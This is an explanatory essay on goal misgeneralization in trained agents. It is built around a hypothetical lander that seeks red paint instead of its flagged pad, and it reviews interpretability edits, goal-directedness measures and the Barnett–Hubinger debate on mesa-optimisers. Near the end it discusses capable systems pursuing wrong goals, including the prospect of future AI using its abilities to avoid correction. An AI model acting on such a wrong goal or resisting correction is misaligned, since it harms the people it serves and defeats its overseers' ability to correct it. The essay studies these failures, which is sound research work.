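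Atrey and colleagues' main example comes from Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. They tested the common belief that trained agents learn to open a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it. A saliency map of one agent highlighted the gap in the bricks. They then mirrored the bricks, first alone and then along with the ball and paddle. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the highlighting should have moved with the gap. Instead, its pattern and strength changed, so the original map was not evidence of a general habit of aiming at tunnels.

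For the lander, a map could easily highlight the pad on every training flight without revealing which feature matters. The flags stand on the painted ground, so a slightly blurred map would cover both. Langosco and colleagues blurred their maps and averaged them over the three colour channels. A map made this way can show where the important pixels are, but not whether their redness or brightness matters.

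Attribution is even harder to interpret when two features always appear together. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) applied a more elaborate form of attribution to their own CoinRun agent. They note that every level ends with both a coin and a long wall. Suppose the critic's estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or it could add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the same estimate on every training level, but a wall without a coin would raise the estimate in the first case and lower it in the second. Attribution would therefore differ between two networks that had so far behaved identically. In normal levels, Hilton and colleagues' maps usually showed coins raising the estimate. Yet when other researchers later moved the coins, the same agent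 ran past them to the end of the level, except when it hit one by accident.

### Removing a feature

The best reply to Atrey and colleagues' objection is to change the feature inside the network and see whether the agent's behaviour changes as predicted. Hilton and colleagues did this with buzzsaws and enemies. They studied the third of their network's five convolutional layers, which produces 32 numbers, called activations, for each position in the image. They searched for combinations of these numbers that accounted for much of the critic's estimate, then found which parts of the game image produced each combination most strongly. One combination responded mainly to buzzsaws and another to enemies moving left.

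To blind the agent to buzzsaws, they edited the weights of the next layer so that it ignored the buzzsaw combination. If a is the list of activations at one position and v is the combination, the next layer now acts as if it had received

a − v × (a · v) / (v · v)

which is a with the part along v taken out. They ran the original agent and two edited ones on 10,000 levels each and recorded what caused the failures.

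| Cause of failure | Original agent | Buzzsaw feature removed | Left-moving enemy feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzsaw | 0.37% | 12.76% | 0.36% |
| Enemy moving left | 0.16% | 0.16% | 4.69% |
| Enemy moving right | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.97% |
| Several causes or other | 0.08% | 0.05% | 0.07% |

Each edit mainly increased the failures it was meant to increase. (Enemies can change direction, which may explain the rise from 0.12% to 0.97%.) These results are much stronger evidence than a map, because the researchers predicted a specific failure and then produced it.

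However, the edit did not remove everything the network used to detect buzzsaws. When the game made buzzsaws completely invisible to the original agent, they caused failures in 32.20% of levels. The edit therefore had only about 39% of the effect of making them invisible, and further editing could not get much past 50% without harming the agent's other abilities.

A similar edit could test the lander even if nobody could separate the paint from the flags in a test flight. The designers would remove the feature for red ground and fly the craft on ordinary training moons. If the craft still flew steadily but no longer found the pads, it must have depended on that feature. If it kept landing on them, the result would be less clear, because the network might have another way of detecting red.

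All this assumes that the network represents paint and flags separately. Hilton and colleagues suspect that features people can interpret tend to arise only where training is varied. CoinRun randomises the arrangement of objects, and the features they could interpret mostly corresponded to objects. They also trained agents on different numbers of levels and had two researchers judge the features. With 100 levels, the researchers could interpret 4% to 53% of the features, depending on the agent and the judge. With 100,000 levels, the range was 70% to 96%. The judgements were subjective, and Hilton and colleagues call their hypothesis "highly unproven". If they are right, the network in Barnett's lander might have a single feature that responds to both paint and flags, because the two never vary separately in its training. Removing that feature would not show which one mattered.

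### Moving the cheese inside the network

Editing can also add something that isn't there. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In training, the cheese was always in a 5 × 5 region in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere after training, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

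The agent's choices were partly predictable. The researchers used about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner split at some point. Always guessing that the agent would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time, while predictions based on three distances, including the distance between the cheese and the split, were right 82.4% of the time. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close by. It therefore appears to pursue either goal depending on the maze, so "seeks the corner" is too simple a description.

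A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at mazes with the cheese in different places and found 11 channels whose activations tracked its position. To test whether the policy used these channels, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with ones from another maze and checked whether the agent's most likely move changed at the point where the paths split. Across 200 mazes, the move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly by encoding the cheese's position, though they also encode something else.

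The researchers then changed a single activation out of 32,768, setting one point in one of the 11 channels to a large positive value. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, though it was harder to steer to places far from the usual route to the top right corner. To measure this, they removed the cheese and calculated the average probability, per step, that the agent would take the direct path to a chosen square. In 13 × 13 mazes the figure was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting actual cheese on the square worked better, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that they had not found.

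In another experiment, the researchers recorded how the layer's activations changed when cheese was present. Subtracting this difference while the agent was choosing its moves made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it did not make the agent more likely to. With a similar edit for the top right corner, adding the difference drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. An edit that has no effect is therefore poor evidence that a feature is unimportant.

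In the lander, the designers could look for a channel that tracks the red pad and activate it over bare ground to the left. If the craft flew left, the policy would be using that channel. The designers would still need images that show the paint without the flags, or the flags without the paint, to find out which one the channel tracks. Mini and colleagues could distinguish the cheese from the corner because they had mazes that separated the two.

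Reading a goal directly from the weights, without looking at activations or behaviour, may be much harder. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) reports an attempt using up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two tasks. A separate program had to learn to identify each network's task from its weights alone, but it failed. The paper's explanation is that many different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour, though it acknowledges that the program itself may have been at fault. Mini and colleagues' method avoids this problem because it does not require a goal to look the same in every network, but someone has to search for the relevant channels again in each new one.

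### Policies that people can read

Another approach is to train a policy that people can read from the start, such as a decision tree. Each branch of the tree compares one input with a threshold, and the results lead to an action. Barnett's three-branch loop is almost a decision tree already, and a reader can quickly see that it never refers to the flags.

Researchers often train a neural network first and then fit a tree to its behaviour, but the tree may not behave exactly like the network. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) introduces SYMPOL, which trains the tree itself with PPO. The tree's yes-or-no questions have no useful gradient, so SYMPOL uses the gradient of a smooth version of each question, while the policy still uses the strict version. The tree that people inspect is therefore the policy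 that acts. The critic is still a neural network, but this doesn't matter here because the critic never chooses an action.

In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, Marton (2026) used SYMPOL in a case study of goal misgeneralization. During training, the goal was always in the top right corner of a small grid world. Inspecting the tree showed that the policy ignored the goal's position, a fault that good training scores would have hidden. A retrained tree could solve the task in tests with the goal in other places.

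Decision trees are easier to read than neural networks but less stable to train, because a small change to a question near the top of a tree can send many situations down different branches. Marton and colleagues reduce this problem by collecting more experience between updates as training goes on. They report that their trees perform about as well as neural networks in most of the environments they tried, though these were standard benchmark tasks. The trees also have to stay small to be readable. SYMPOL's had about 50 nodes on average, whereas an earlier method produced trees with 1,000, which few people could follow.

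The inputs must be meaningful as well. A 64 × 64 colour image contains 12,288 numbers, and a tree that tested them one at a time would need far more than 50 nodes to find a pad that moves around. The lander's tree would need inputs such as the positions of the red ground and the flags. If no question in the tree used the flags' position, the designers would know without a test flight that the policy ignored it. But something has to extract those positions from the camera image, and if that is another neural network, it may have the same problem. The tree could contain the sensible rule "fly towards the pad" while the network that locates the pad recognises it by its red paint.

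## Telling a wrong goal from a missing skill

Three hypothetical landers are each tested on 100 flights, with a red crater at one site and a flagged blue pad at the other. Each reaches the flagged pad ten times.

| Lander | Lands on flagged pad | Lands softly in red crater | Lands softly at places unrelated to paint or flags | Crashes | Hovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-seeking | 10 | 84 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
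| Crashing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 10 |
| Scattered | 10 | 0 | 84 | 6 | 0 |

If a landing between the flags earns 1 and everything else earns 0, all three landers have an average return of 0.10. Designers who saw only this number could not tell that one lander needs flying practice while another flies very well to the wrong place. If the reward also penalised crashes, the crashing lander would score lowest, but the red-seeking and scattered landers could still score the same.

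### Flying and finding the pad

Counting soft landings anywhere gives a rough measure of flying skill. The red-seeking and scattered landers each land softly 94 times out of 100, and the crashing lander only ten. The count doesn't show what is wrong with the scattered lander. It may fail to recognise a pad that isn't red, or it may have learned to land gently wherever it is.

Testers can measure recognition separately. They could first return the scattered lander to its training moons. If it lands on 95 of 100 red, flagged pads there, it can still find a pad that has both marks. They could then put flags on unpainted ground, with no red anywhere, and check whether the lander lands there more often than on the same spot without flags. If the flags make no difference, the lander doesn't act on them, though its network may still encode their position. To check that, testers could train a probe,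 a small program that predicts the flags' position from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, but not that the policy uses it.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines these steps, starting with ordinary capability tests, then changing the environment, and finally probing the activations. It tests capability first because an agent pursuing the right goal may still fail consistently if the task is beyond it.

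*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses subtasks to estimate what each model can do, then measures how fully the model uses those abilities on the whole task. The same idea works for a lander. Suppose a craft can land softly at a given position on 94% of flights, and a probe locates the flags in 95% of images. If the two kinds of error are independent, a craft that used both abilities to reach the flags would succeed on about 89% of flights. A success rate of 10% would be much too low to explain by errors in landing or in locating the flags.

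Abdel Sadek and colleagues made a similar check before calling a low score goal misgeneralization. They scored their agents on the proxy goal and also measured ordinary return on non-distinguishing levels, where the agents performed capably. Neither measurement is enough alone. For example, a craft might fly perfectly on its training moons but switch off its engines when it sees a blue pad, and only its poor proxy score on the new moons would show the loss of skill.

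### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues formalize the distinction by asking whether some goal explains the agent's movements better than a simple rule with no goal does.

The method comes from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) and builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that people explain some systems mechanically and others as if they had beliefs and desires. Newton's laws are more useful for a falling stone than saying it "wants" to reach the ground, which would not explain why it follows a parabola. For a neural network that plays Go well, a mechanical description would be a long list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts much of its behavior. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description ("heat when it is cold") and the goal ("keep the room near this temperature") are about equally simple.

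In this framework an agent is a system that one describes by its goal, and a device is a system that one describes by a rule from inputs to actions. A trajectory is the record of one episode's situations and actions. The test calculates two probabilities for it:

- agent probability = sum over all goals of (prior probability of the goal) × (probability of the trajectory if the agent pursues that goal)
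- device probability = sum over all devices of (prior probability of the device) × (probability of the trajectory if that device is acting)

Each sum is called a mixture because it averages over many possible explanations. The prior probabilities are how plausible each goal or device is before anyone sees the trajectory. Langosco and colleagues define a policy's goal as misgeneralized if the policy gets low reward in the test and the agent probability is higher than the device probability, on average over the policy's test trajectories.

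Suppose an agent in a gridworld with four possible moves makes ten moves, and each is the only best move towards a particular square. To allow for mistakes, we can assume that the agent makes a best move with some probability and average over all values of that probability from 0 to 1, which gives 1/11 for ten best moves out of ten. If there are 400 equally likely goals and only one fits the path, the probability of these moves from an agent pursuing one of the goals is about 1/11 × 1/400, or 1 in 4,400. Guessing every move at random would produce them with probability (1/4)¹⁰, or about 1 in a million. The goal is therefore a much better explanation than guessing, even after accounting for the 400 possible goals. If only five of the ten moves had been best moves, the same calculation would give about 1 in 269 million, which is far worse than guessing.

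### The gridworld results

Langosco and colleagues tried the test on four kinds of trajectory in a 20 × 20 gridworld. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation. The last column is the probability that the trajectory came from an agent, assuming agents and devices were equally likely beforehand.

| Trajectory | Agent | Device | Probability of an agent |
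|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization: goes to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure: mostly wanders | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust: reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For the misgeneralizing trajectory, the difference of 15.9 means that an agent is about 8 million times as likely as a device. For the capability failure, the last column shows that a device is about 14 times as likely as an agent. The robust trajectory looks just as goal-directed as the misgeneralizing one, so the low reward is needed to tell them apart. Once an agent has been identified, the calculation can also be used to rank the possible goals by how well each explains the trajectory.

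These results test the definition but add no evidence about trained agents, because the researchers scripted all the trajectories. The misgeneralizing path is the shortest route to the old goal, which imitates the behaviour of their trained maze agents. The capability failure moves at random for 50 steps unless it crosses the route from the old start to the old goal, in which case it follows that route. Guessing 50 moves at random would score 50 × ln 4, or about 69.3, almost exactly the device score in the table. Here, "device" therefore means little more than that no goal explains the path. Orseau and colleagues got a similar result, with 100 random moves scoring 141.64 as a device and 144.11 as an agent.

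The definition can also misclassify the scattered lander. Suppose it heads straight for a different patch of ground on each flight. The goal of reaching that patch then explains the flight well, and the return is low. A test that scores each trajectory separately would call this goal misgeneralization, even though no single destination explains all the flights. Testers could avoid this by measuring how well one goal explains all 100 flights together. "Reach red ground" would explain the red-seeking lander's flights well, but no goal based on place or colour would explain the scattered lander's.

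### Which goals and which devices

The result depends heavily on which explanations the calculation allows. Orseau and colleagues describe a trajectory that heads for one balloon and then turns towards another. It scores 64.5 as a device and 92.1 as an agent with one fixed goal. Lower scores are better, so the device explanation fits much better. But if agents may occasionally change goals, the same trajectory scores 30.3 as an agent, and the agent explanation fits much better instead.

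The classification also depends on which inputs devices can use. In the gridworld, a device can respond to the kind of cell in front of it but has no information about where the goal is. Such a rule can describe following a wall, but not easily heading for a distant corner. Barnett's three-branch loop in *malign generalization without internal search* takes the direction of the red ground as an input. If devices could use that input too, the loop would be a very simple device, and it would predict the lander's flights about as well as the goal of reaching red ground. Like the thermostat, the lander could then count as either a device or a system with a goal. An evaluator who gave simple devices a high prior probability might conclude that the lander had no goal to misgeneralize, although it would still land in the crater.

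Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this dependence is unavoidable, because any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a frame of reference. Allowing every conceivable goal does not help, because a goal that rewards exactly the actions the agent took would explain any behaviour perfectly, including a crash.

The calculation is also impractical outside small worlds. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it soon becomes intractable and that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define. In a 20 × 20 grid, a computer can easily work out the best move from every square towards every goal. The standard lander, however, has six continuous measurements and two leg contacts. Dividing each measurement into 100 ranges gives 4 trillion combinations, and the computer would have to find the best action in each one for every possible goal. It would be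 more realistic to train an agent for each goal and see which trajectories it produces, but each of the researchers' training runs took about 30 hours on a graphics processor. At that rate, even 400 goals would take 12,000 hours.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the choice between agent and device with a score. For a given go, the method considers policies at every level of competence, each as random as that level permits, and finds the one that best predicts what the system did. The score is how much better that policy predicts the behaviour than random guessing does. In the paper's example, a mouse must go left or right to reach some cheese. If it always goes towards the cheese, the score is ln 2, or 0.69. If it does so 80% of the time, the score is 0.19, and if it moves at random, the score is 0.

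If a craft flies to the red site on 80% of flights, it would also score 0.19 for red ground. But if the flags are always at the other site, it would score 0.19 for the flags too, because the measure treats consistent avoidance as equally goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues mention that avoidance could have a negative sign. A more serious limitation is that the score describes behaviour only in the situations where it was measured. On Barnett's training moons, red ground and flagged ground would score the same. MacDermott and colleagues leave separating true goals from spurious ones to future work, and their experiments use a 4 × 10 gridworld.

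### What counts as being able

Shah and colleagues define capabilities and goals without using probabilities over goals. A system is capable of a task in some setting if people can tune it to do the task well there quickly, compared with training a system from scratch. Tuning could mean training the system further on a little data or, for a language model, writing a better prompt. The system's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well without tuning.

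Goal misgeneralization has three conditions. In the test setting, the system must be capable of the intended goal, behave inconsistently with that goal, and behave consistently with some other goal. The system doesn't need to represent a goal internally or want to pursue one. The red-seeking lander meets the last two conditions, since it reaches red ground on 84% of flights, but someone still has to test whether it could land on blue pads after a little tuning. The scattered lander is again hard to classify, because it performs the task "land softly somewhere" on 94% of flights. Shah and colleagues require their examples to involve a non-trivial task, and whether landing anywhere is trivial depends on how rough the ground is.

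One example uses Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Its prompt contained ten worked examples of a computer evaluating expressions such as "x + y − 3" after asking a person for the unknown values. The instructions told the computer to give the value once it knew all the variables, and each worked example had exactly two unknowns. The model correctly handled new expressions with one or three unknowns. When there were none, it often asked a pointless question first. Given "6 + 2", it asked "What's 6?" and then gave the correct answer of 8.

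The model could do the arithmetic in this case, though it made some arithmetic errors elsewhere, and it could ask for values when it needed them. Its behaviour fits the goal of asking at least one question before answering, which agreed with the intended goal in all ten examples. Adding an example with no unknowns to the prompt would test its capability. If the pointless questions stopped, the model would have been capable under the definition.

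In another example, an agent earns a point for each tree it chops in a small grid that holds up to ten trees. Trees grow back faster when more are standing. Under the paper's formula, the chance of a new tree at each step is about 29% with nine trees left, 9% with one, and one in a million with none. The best policy is therefore to leave most trees alone when they are scarce. The agent learns continuously, without a separate test or a reset.

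Early on, the agent chopped so badly that getting faster always brought more reward, so its behaviour fit both sustainable chopping and chopping as fast as possible. The agent's own improving skill then caused the shift that separated the two goals. It cleared most of the 256 copies of the grid and earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the trees alone when only a few remained, and both the trees and the reward recovered.

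### Retraining as a test

The definition of capability refers to tuning, so brief retraining is a natural test. Suppose a new network needs 50,000 flights on moons with blue pads and red craters before it lands on 90% of the pads, while the red-seeking lander needs only 500 on the same moons. This suggests that the red-seeking lander already had most of what the task requires. If the crashing lander needs 40,000, it probably had little useful skill in those conditions.

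Fast recovery does not show which parts of the task the craft could already do. Learning to fly may take up nearly all of the 50,000 flights, and learning to recognise a flagged blue pad may take only 500. In that case, the red-seeking lander might have been unable to recognise the pad before retraining. To test this, designers could retrain a third network that can land softly but has never seen a pad. If it also learns to land on the pad in 500 flights, the result shows only that flying skill carries over. If it needs 5,000, the red-seeking lander probably had some other useful skill before retraining, such as detecting flags. The scattered lander might also recover in 500 flights, so speed alone would not reveal which goal a craft had been pursuing.

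Retraining can also replace one proxy with another. If every new pad is blue, a craft that followed red paint may learn to follow blue paint and reach the pads on 90% of flights without using the flags. Designers would need to test it again with flags on unpainted ground before concluding that it had learned the intended goal.

Slow recovery is ambiguous too, because a craft that almost never lands on a blue pad gets little evidence that blue pads are worth visiting. The tree-chopping agent took a long time to recover partly because it had left itself almost no trees to learn from. When the minimum growth rate was set to zero, the trees never came back and the agent could not recover, but this change is not evidence of how skilled the agent was. Testers can reduce this problem by starting some retraining flights close to the blue pad, or by giving the craft recordings of successful landings.

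"Quickly" also has no agreed limit. A case of 500 flights against 50,000 is clear, but one of 20,000 against 50,000 is not. Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional and hope later work will provide a better one.

### When skill and goal both fail

Poor vision can look like either kind of failure. In slides on their paper, Langosco and colleagues illustrate capability failure with a CoinRun agent whose view they corrupted by changing the contrast, but they give no figures. Such an agent may still know when to jump but not see the buzzsaw it should jump over. It may also keep running right, as it did with normal contrast, and die sooner. If testers then moved the coins and the agent ran past them before hitting a buzzsaw, it would have both a wrong goal and a damaged skill. Testers could separate the two by lowering the contrast in stages and recording how often the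 agent dies and which way it is heading at each stage.

The case is harder if the lander's camera has no blue channel, so that the blue pad looks black. The yellow flags still show up in the red and green channels, so the missing channel does not explain why the lander ignores them. With some retraining it could learn to follow the flags. It is therefore capable of the intended goal, and flying to the crater instead would count as goal misgeneralization.

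If the flags were also blue and just as hard to see against the ground, no retraining could teach the craft to find the pad. A skilful flight to the crater would still meet Langosco and colleagues' definition, which requires only low reward and goal-directed behaviour. Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure, because the craft could not have reached the intended goal. Shah and colleagues' definition is more useful to the designers here, since it points to the camera as the thing to fix.

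Partial failures can make a lander with no preference appear to have one. Imagine a fourth lander that heads for the crater on 50 of 100 flights and for the flagged pad on the other 50. The ground around the pad is much rougher, so the lander crashes on 40 of its approaches to the pad and on only five of its approaches to the crater. Of its 55 soft landings, 45 (82%) are in the crater, which could be mistaken for a strong preference for red. Recording the direction of flight before the craft reached the rough ground would show that it headed for both sites equally often.

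Some agents also use the same judgement to choose a target and to work out how to reach it. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concerns agents that propose targets and then estimate whether they can reach them. A bad estimate can make the agent fail to reach a sensible target or favour one it should have rejected. The paper accepts the division between goals and capabilities as a sensible way to describe behaviour, but it argues that correcting these estimates reduces both kinds of failure. If such an agent went to the wrong place, that would not show that a separate part of the system was responsible for its goal.

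### Which failure is more dangerous

Langosco and colleagues argue that a wrong goal may be more dangerous than a lack of skill. A capable agent with a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad situations, whereas an incapable one can only cause accidents. An incompetent lander is unlikely to reach any particular bad place, because getting there requires steering. The red-seeking lander will reach red ground even if it is far away and behind obstacles. Shah and colleagues extend the argument to future AI systems that could use their abilities to avoid correction, although they describe their most detailed story as speculative and quite implausible as written.

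The damage a wrong goal does depends on where it leads. Suppose a crash does 100 units of damage and hovering does none. The crashing lander then does 80 units per flight on average. The red-seeking lander does 6 units through crashes, plus 0.84 times the damage of a crater landing, so it is more harmful only if a crater landing does more than about 88 units. It does much less damage than the crashing lander if a crew can recover the craft from the crater, but much more if the red ground is the roof of an occupied building. An incompetent system can also cause a catastrophe if it controls something dangerous.

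It is also uncertain how often capable systems fail by consistently pursuing one wrong goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a system's error into bias (repeating the same mistake) and variance (making different mistakes on different attempts). It compares failures dominated by bias to misalignment and those dominated by variance to industrial accidents. In a synthetic environment the paper reports, variance comes to dominate as models get larger, which would make accident-like failures more common in more capable systems.

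The three landers give some reason for caution about inferring a goal from bias. If each outcome in the opening table counts as a separate answer, and each scattered landing is at a different place, variance accounts for about 16% of the red-seeking lander's squared error and about 54% of the scattered lander's. It accounts for only 19% of the crashing lander's, because that lander makes the same mistake on most flights. The crashing lander's error is therefore almost as consistent as the red-seeking lander's, even though all it lacks is the ability to fly.

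## Whether the lander is mistaken or has another goal

Someone who watches the lander settle in the red crater might say that it is mistaken about where the pad is, or that it wants to be on red ground. Barnett argued that both descriptions fit the flight equally well. The difference matters to the designers because a mistaken lander might correct itself when it learns more, while one that wants red ground would not. The difference also affects what they should look for inside the network.

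### An agent that works through a list

Barnett was arguing against the framework of *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), the paper that introduced mesa-optimisers. Evan Hubinger, one of its authors, explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the objective a mesa-optimiser pursues may differ from the one its designers trained it on. Under the paper's definition, a system is a mesa-optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans and scores them by an objective explicitly represented inside it.

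Barnett's counterexample is a "switch-case agent", named after the programming statement that selects an action according to the case. The agent identifies the state of the world, carries out the actions listed for that state, and repeats. It never compares alternatives or computes a score. The lander's three branches are such a list, and they steer it competently to the wrong place. An agent can therefore fail in this way without any internal search.

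Barnett argues that even such a simple agent could do much harm, because each entry in its list could call a subroutine, a separate piece of program, of any complexity, such as one that proves a theorem or computes the fastest route to Paris. Some subroutines could run powerful searches, so agents built around search would have no competitive advantage. The list would still determine which subroutine to run, so a fault in it could send the whole system to the wrong place.

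He concludes that there is no fundamental barrier to such an agent becoming highly competent, but he gives no evidence that training tends to produce agents with this structure.

### The same landing under two descriptions

In Barnett's general account, the agent fails because it is "mistaken" about the state of the world, acting as if the world were in state 1 when it is in state 2. The lander doesn't quite fit this account. Its first branch checks whether the red ground is to the left, and it is. If we renamed the branch "the pad is to the left", the program would be wrong about the world, although it would fire the engines exactly as before.

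Barnett makes much the same point, calling "mistaken" an anthropomorphism because the craft located the red ground correctly. He says we could equally well model the craft as having goals contrary to ours. He concludes that the failure is not purely an error of knowledge, so we can't simply expect the craft to correct itself as it learns more.

I think the conclusion is right for his lander, but it does not follow from the fact that two descriptions fit one flight. The descriptions imply different behavior when the craft receives new information. Suppose three landers all fly to the red crater.

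| Lander | After a sharper view of the red ground | After reliable news that flags mark the pad |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett's three-branch loop | Lands in the crater more precisely | No change |
| Aims for the pad, and takes red ground to be the pad | Lands in the crater more precisely | Flies to the blue pad |
| Aims for red ground, whatever it is | Lands in the crater more precisely | No change |

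Only the second lander is mistaken in the ordinary sense. Information about the flags can redirect it only if its network represents the pad separately from red ground, can revise the link between the two, and steers toward its current estimate of the pad's location.

Such a lander could correct itself quickly. Suppose it assigns 99% probability to "paint marks the pad" and 1% to "flags mark the pad". It lands in the crater and receives a signal that the landing earned nothing. This signal would appear 1% of the time if paint marked the pad and 99% of the time if flags did. The odds, which were 99 to 1 in favour of paint, become even, and a second such landing makes them 99 to 1 in favour of flags. But if the lander had started with zero probability for flags, no number of failed landings would have changed its estimate.

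Barnett's loop has no estimate to revise. More training could change its branches, but that would replace the policy, whereas the second lander can change course with the policy it already has. An agent can also receive the right information and still not change course. The agent in DeepMind's world of coloured spheres had its past reward among its inputs, but kept following the anti-expert while its score fell.

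People's beliefs and goals are also hard to separate. The *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* describes this as a long-standing obstacle to building an AI that learns human values, because that requires separating the values behind people's behaviour from their beliefs and planning, and there is no clear way to do so. The lander is easier in one respect, since its designers can give it information and repeat the flight as often as they like.

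### Does a list of conditions have an objective?

Hubinger replied that Barnett had described "just optimization where the objective is determined by a switch statement". On this view, the agent has a piecewise objective, pursuing one thing in some circumstances and another in others.

Barnett answered with the example of a person who is told to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. Barnett thought it more natural to describe this person as following an instruction with two cases than as maximising the probability of being a doctor in worlds with heads and a lawyer in worlds with tails. Hubinger thought piecewise objectives were perfectly natural. He also argued that a fixed list of cases is easy to read, so interpretability tools should be able to recover the objective, and most of the difficulty would still lie in the optimisation itself.

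Barnett objected that one can attribute an objective to anything after the fact. A calculator, for example, could be said to maximise the probability of displaying whatever its source code makes it display. The *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* mentions a similar problem with mechanical definitions of optimisation, which tend to count a bottle cap as an optimiser of "water kept in the bottle". A researcher who studied the maze-solving network has made the same complaint about reward functions inferred from an agent's behaviour. Such a function may fit the observed behaviour perfectly without helping to predict what the agent will do next.

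In each case, the best test seems to me to be whether the proposed goal helps people predict behavior. Someone who has watched a few flights can use a short description like "reach red ground" to predict the landing on a moon with a new arrangement of craters. No one can use the calculator's objective to predict anything without running the code. A piecewise objective with two or three pieces is closer to "reach red ground", while one with a separate piece for every situation is no better than the calculator's objective.

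Hubinger was more worried about a case in which the conditions themselves depend on the agent's own optimisation, perhaps through many layers. He thought humans were somewhat like this and that AI systems might be too. He and Barnett then agreed to continue by video call, so the public thread ends without a resolution.

### Search inside the subroutines

Another commenter noticed that computing the fastest route to Paris is itself a search. The commenter argued that an agent is a real alternative to search only if none of its subroutines, alone or in combination, searches over actions. An enormous look-up table could in principle work without search, but it would probably not be competitive. Humans evolved to search over actions, and might not have if bundles of rules had worked as well.

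The commenter also sketched an agent with two simple reflexes, one for pain and one for an attractive mate, which otherwise searches for the action that will lead to the most grandchildren. Removing the reflexes would hardly change the agent, so calling it a list of conditions would obscure the search that determines most of its behavior.

Barnett replied that he had never ruled out search in the subroutines. He had claimed that the fault could lie in the outer list that calls them. The commenter accepted this and withdrew the objection. The reply narrows Barnett's claim considerably. A lander that identifies its destination by red paint and then calls an excellent route planner fits his description, but it also fits Hubinger's, with "reach red ground" as the objective that the list passes to the planner. Barnett and Hubinger would therefore agree on where the fault is but disagree about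 what to call it.

The comparison with humans is also disputed. In the discussion of his earlier post on mesa-optimisers, Barnett argued that people don't meet the 2019 definition, because the brain usually considers three or four options at most and relies mostly on quick rules of thumb. A critic raised the September 11 attackers, who must have searched among plans. Barnett allowed that terrorist organisations might deliberate in this way, but said he was thinking of ordinary activity such as walking around or looking for food. However, deliberate planning is the more important case for anyone worried about harm.

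Ant colonies make it even harder to distinguish a mistake from a different goal. A commenter pointed out that a colony's behaviour amounts to a search even if no single ant searches, and that this pattern occasionally breaks down into a "death spiral". Someone examining one ant would find only simple reactions.

Rohin Shah agreed in the Alignment Newsletter that powerful agents could be "following heuristics" rather than "doing search", but said that people with different intuitions had not found the post convincing. He had gone further in his comment on Barnett's earlier post, where he called it very unlikely that most powerful AI systems would be optimisers in the 2019 sense. He also disclosed that Barnett had written that earlier post just after talking with him, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the view separately.

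### Goals as a way of speaking

One reader of the lander post thought Barnett should have gone further. If "mistaken" and "has other goals" are interchangeable, perhaps both attribute dispositions to the craft that it doesn't have. The reader admitted they had no better vocabulary.

jbkjr (2021), in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, likewise argues that no fact independent of an observer settles whether a system is an agent. Gordon Seidoh Worley commented that this holds for whether anything "is" anything. If he is right, the word "goal" is in no more trouble than the word "crater", and we can keep using both where they help. The agents-and-devices test ran into a practical form of the same problem, since its verdict depended on which explanations the evaluator allowed.

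In the discussion of Barnett's earlier post, one commenter suggested a more moderate position, which drops the claim that trained systems are optimisers but keeps the claim that their goals can differ from the reward used to train them. This requires only a distinction between what a system pursues and what its training rewarded, whatever goals turn out to be. It fits the lander well, because the designers can establish that the craft heads for red ground without deciding whether it is an optimiser.

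### Where to look, and how far the failure reaches

The dispute matters for inspection. If a network contains a planner and a separate representation of its objective, inspectors could find and read the objective before deployment. One commenter on Barnett's earlier post hoped that this separation would let researchers divide models into parts, by design or with interpretability tools. If the network is a large collection of reactions, there may be no objective to find. A tool built to extract one could then return nothing, or a tidy summary that leaves out the branch that causes trouble.

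An inspection could miss the fault in the lander with a route planner, even though this lander runs a search that can be examined. The planner takes a destination and returns a good route, so an inspector who tested only the planner would find no error. The error is in the earlier step that supplies the position of the red ground as the destination.

Search also affects how effectively an agent can pursue a wrong goal. Suppose a ridge, unlike anything on the training moons, stands between the craft and the red crater. Barnett's three branches would push the craft sideways into the ridge, which is a capability failure. A craft that planned its route could fly over the ridge and land in the crater. This is the strongest point in Hubinger's favour. He accepted that simple agents can keep their skills while pursuing the wrong objective, but thought that capabilities robust enough to pose a serious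 risk probably need optimisation, though he said he remained quite uncertain.

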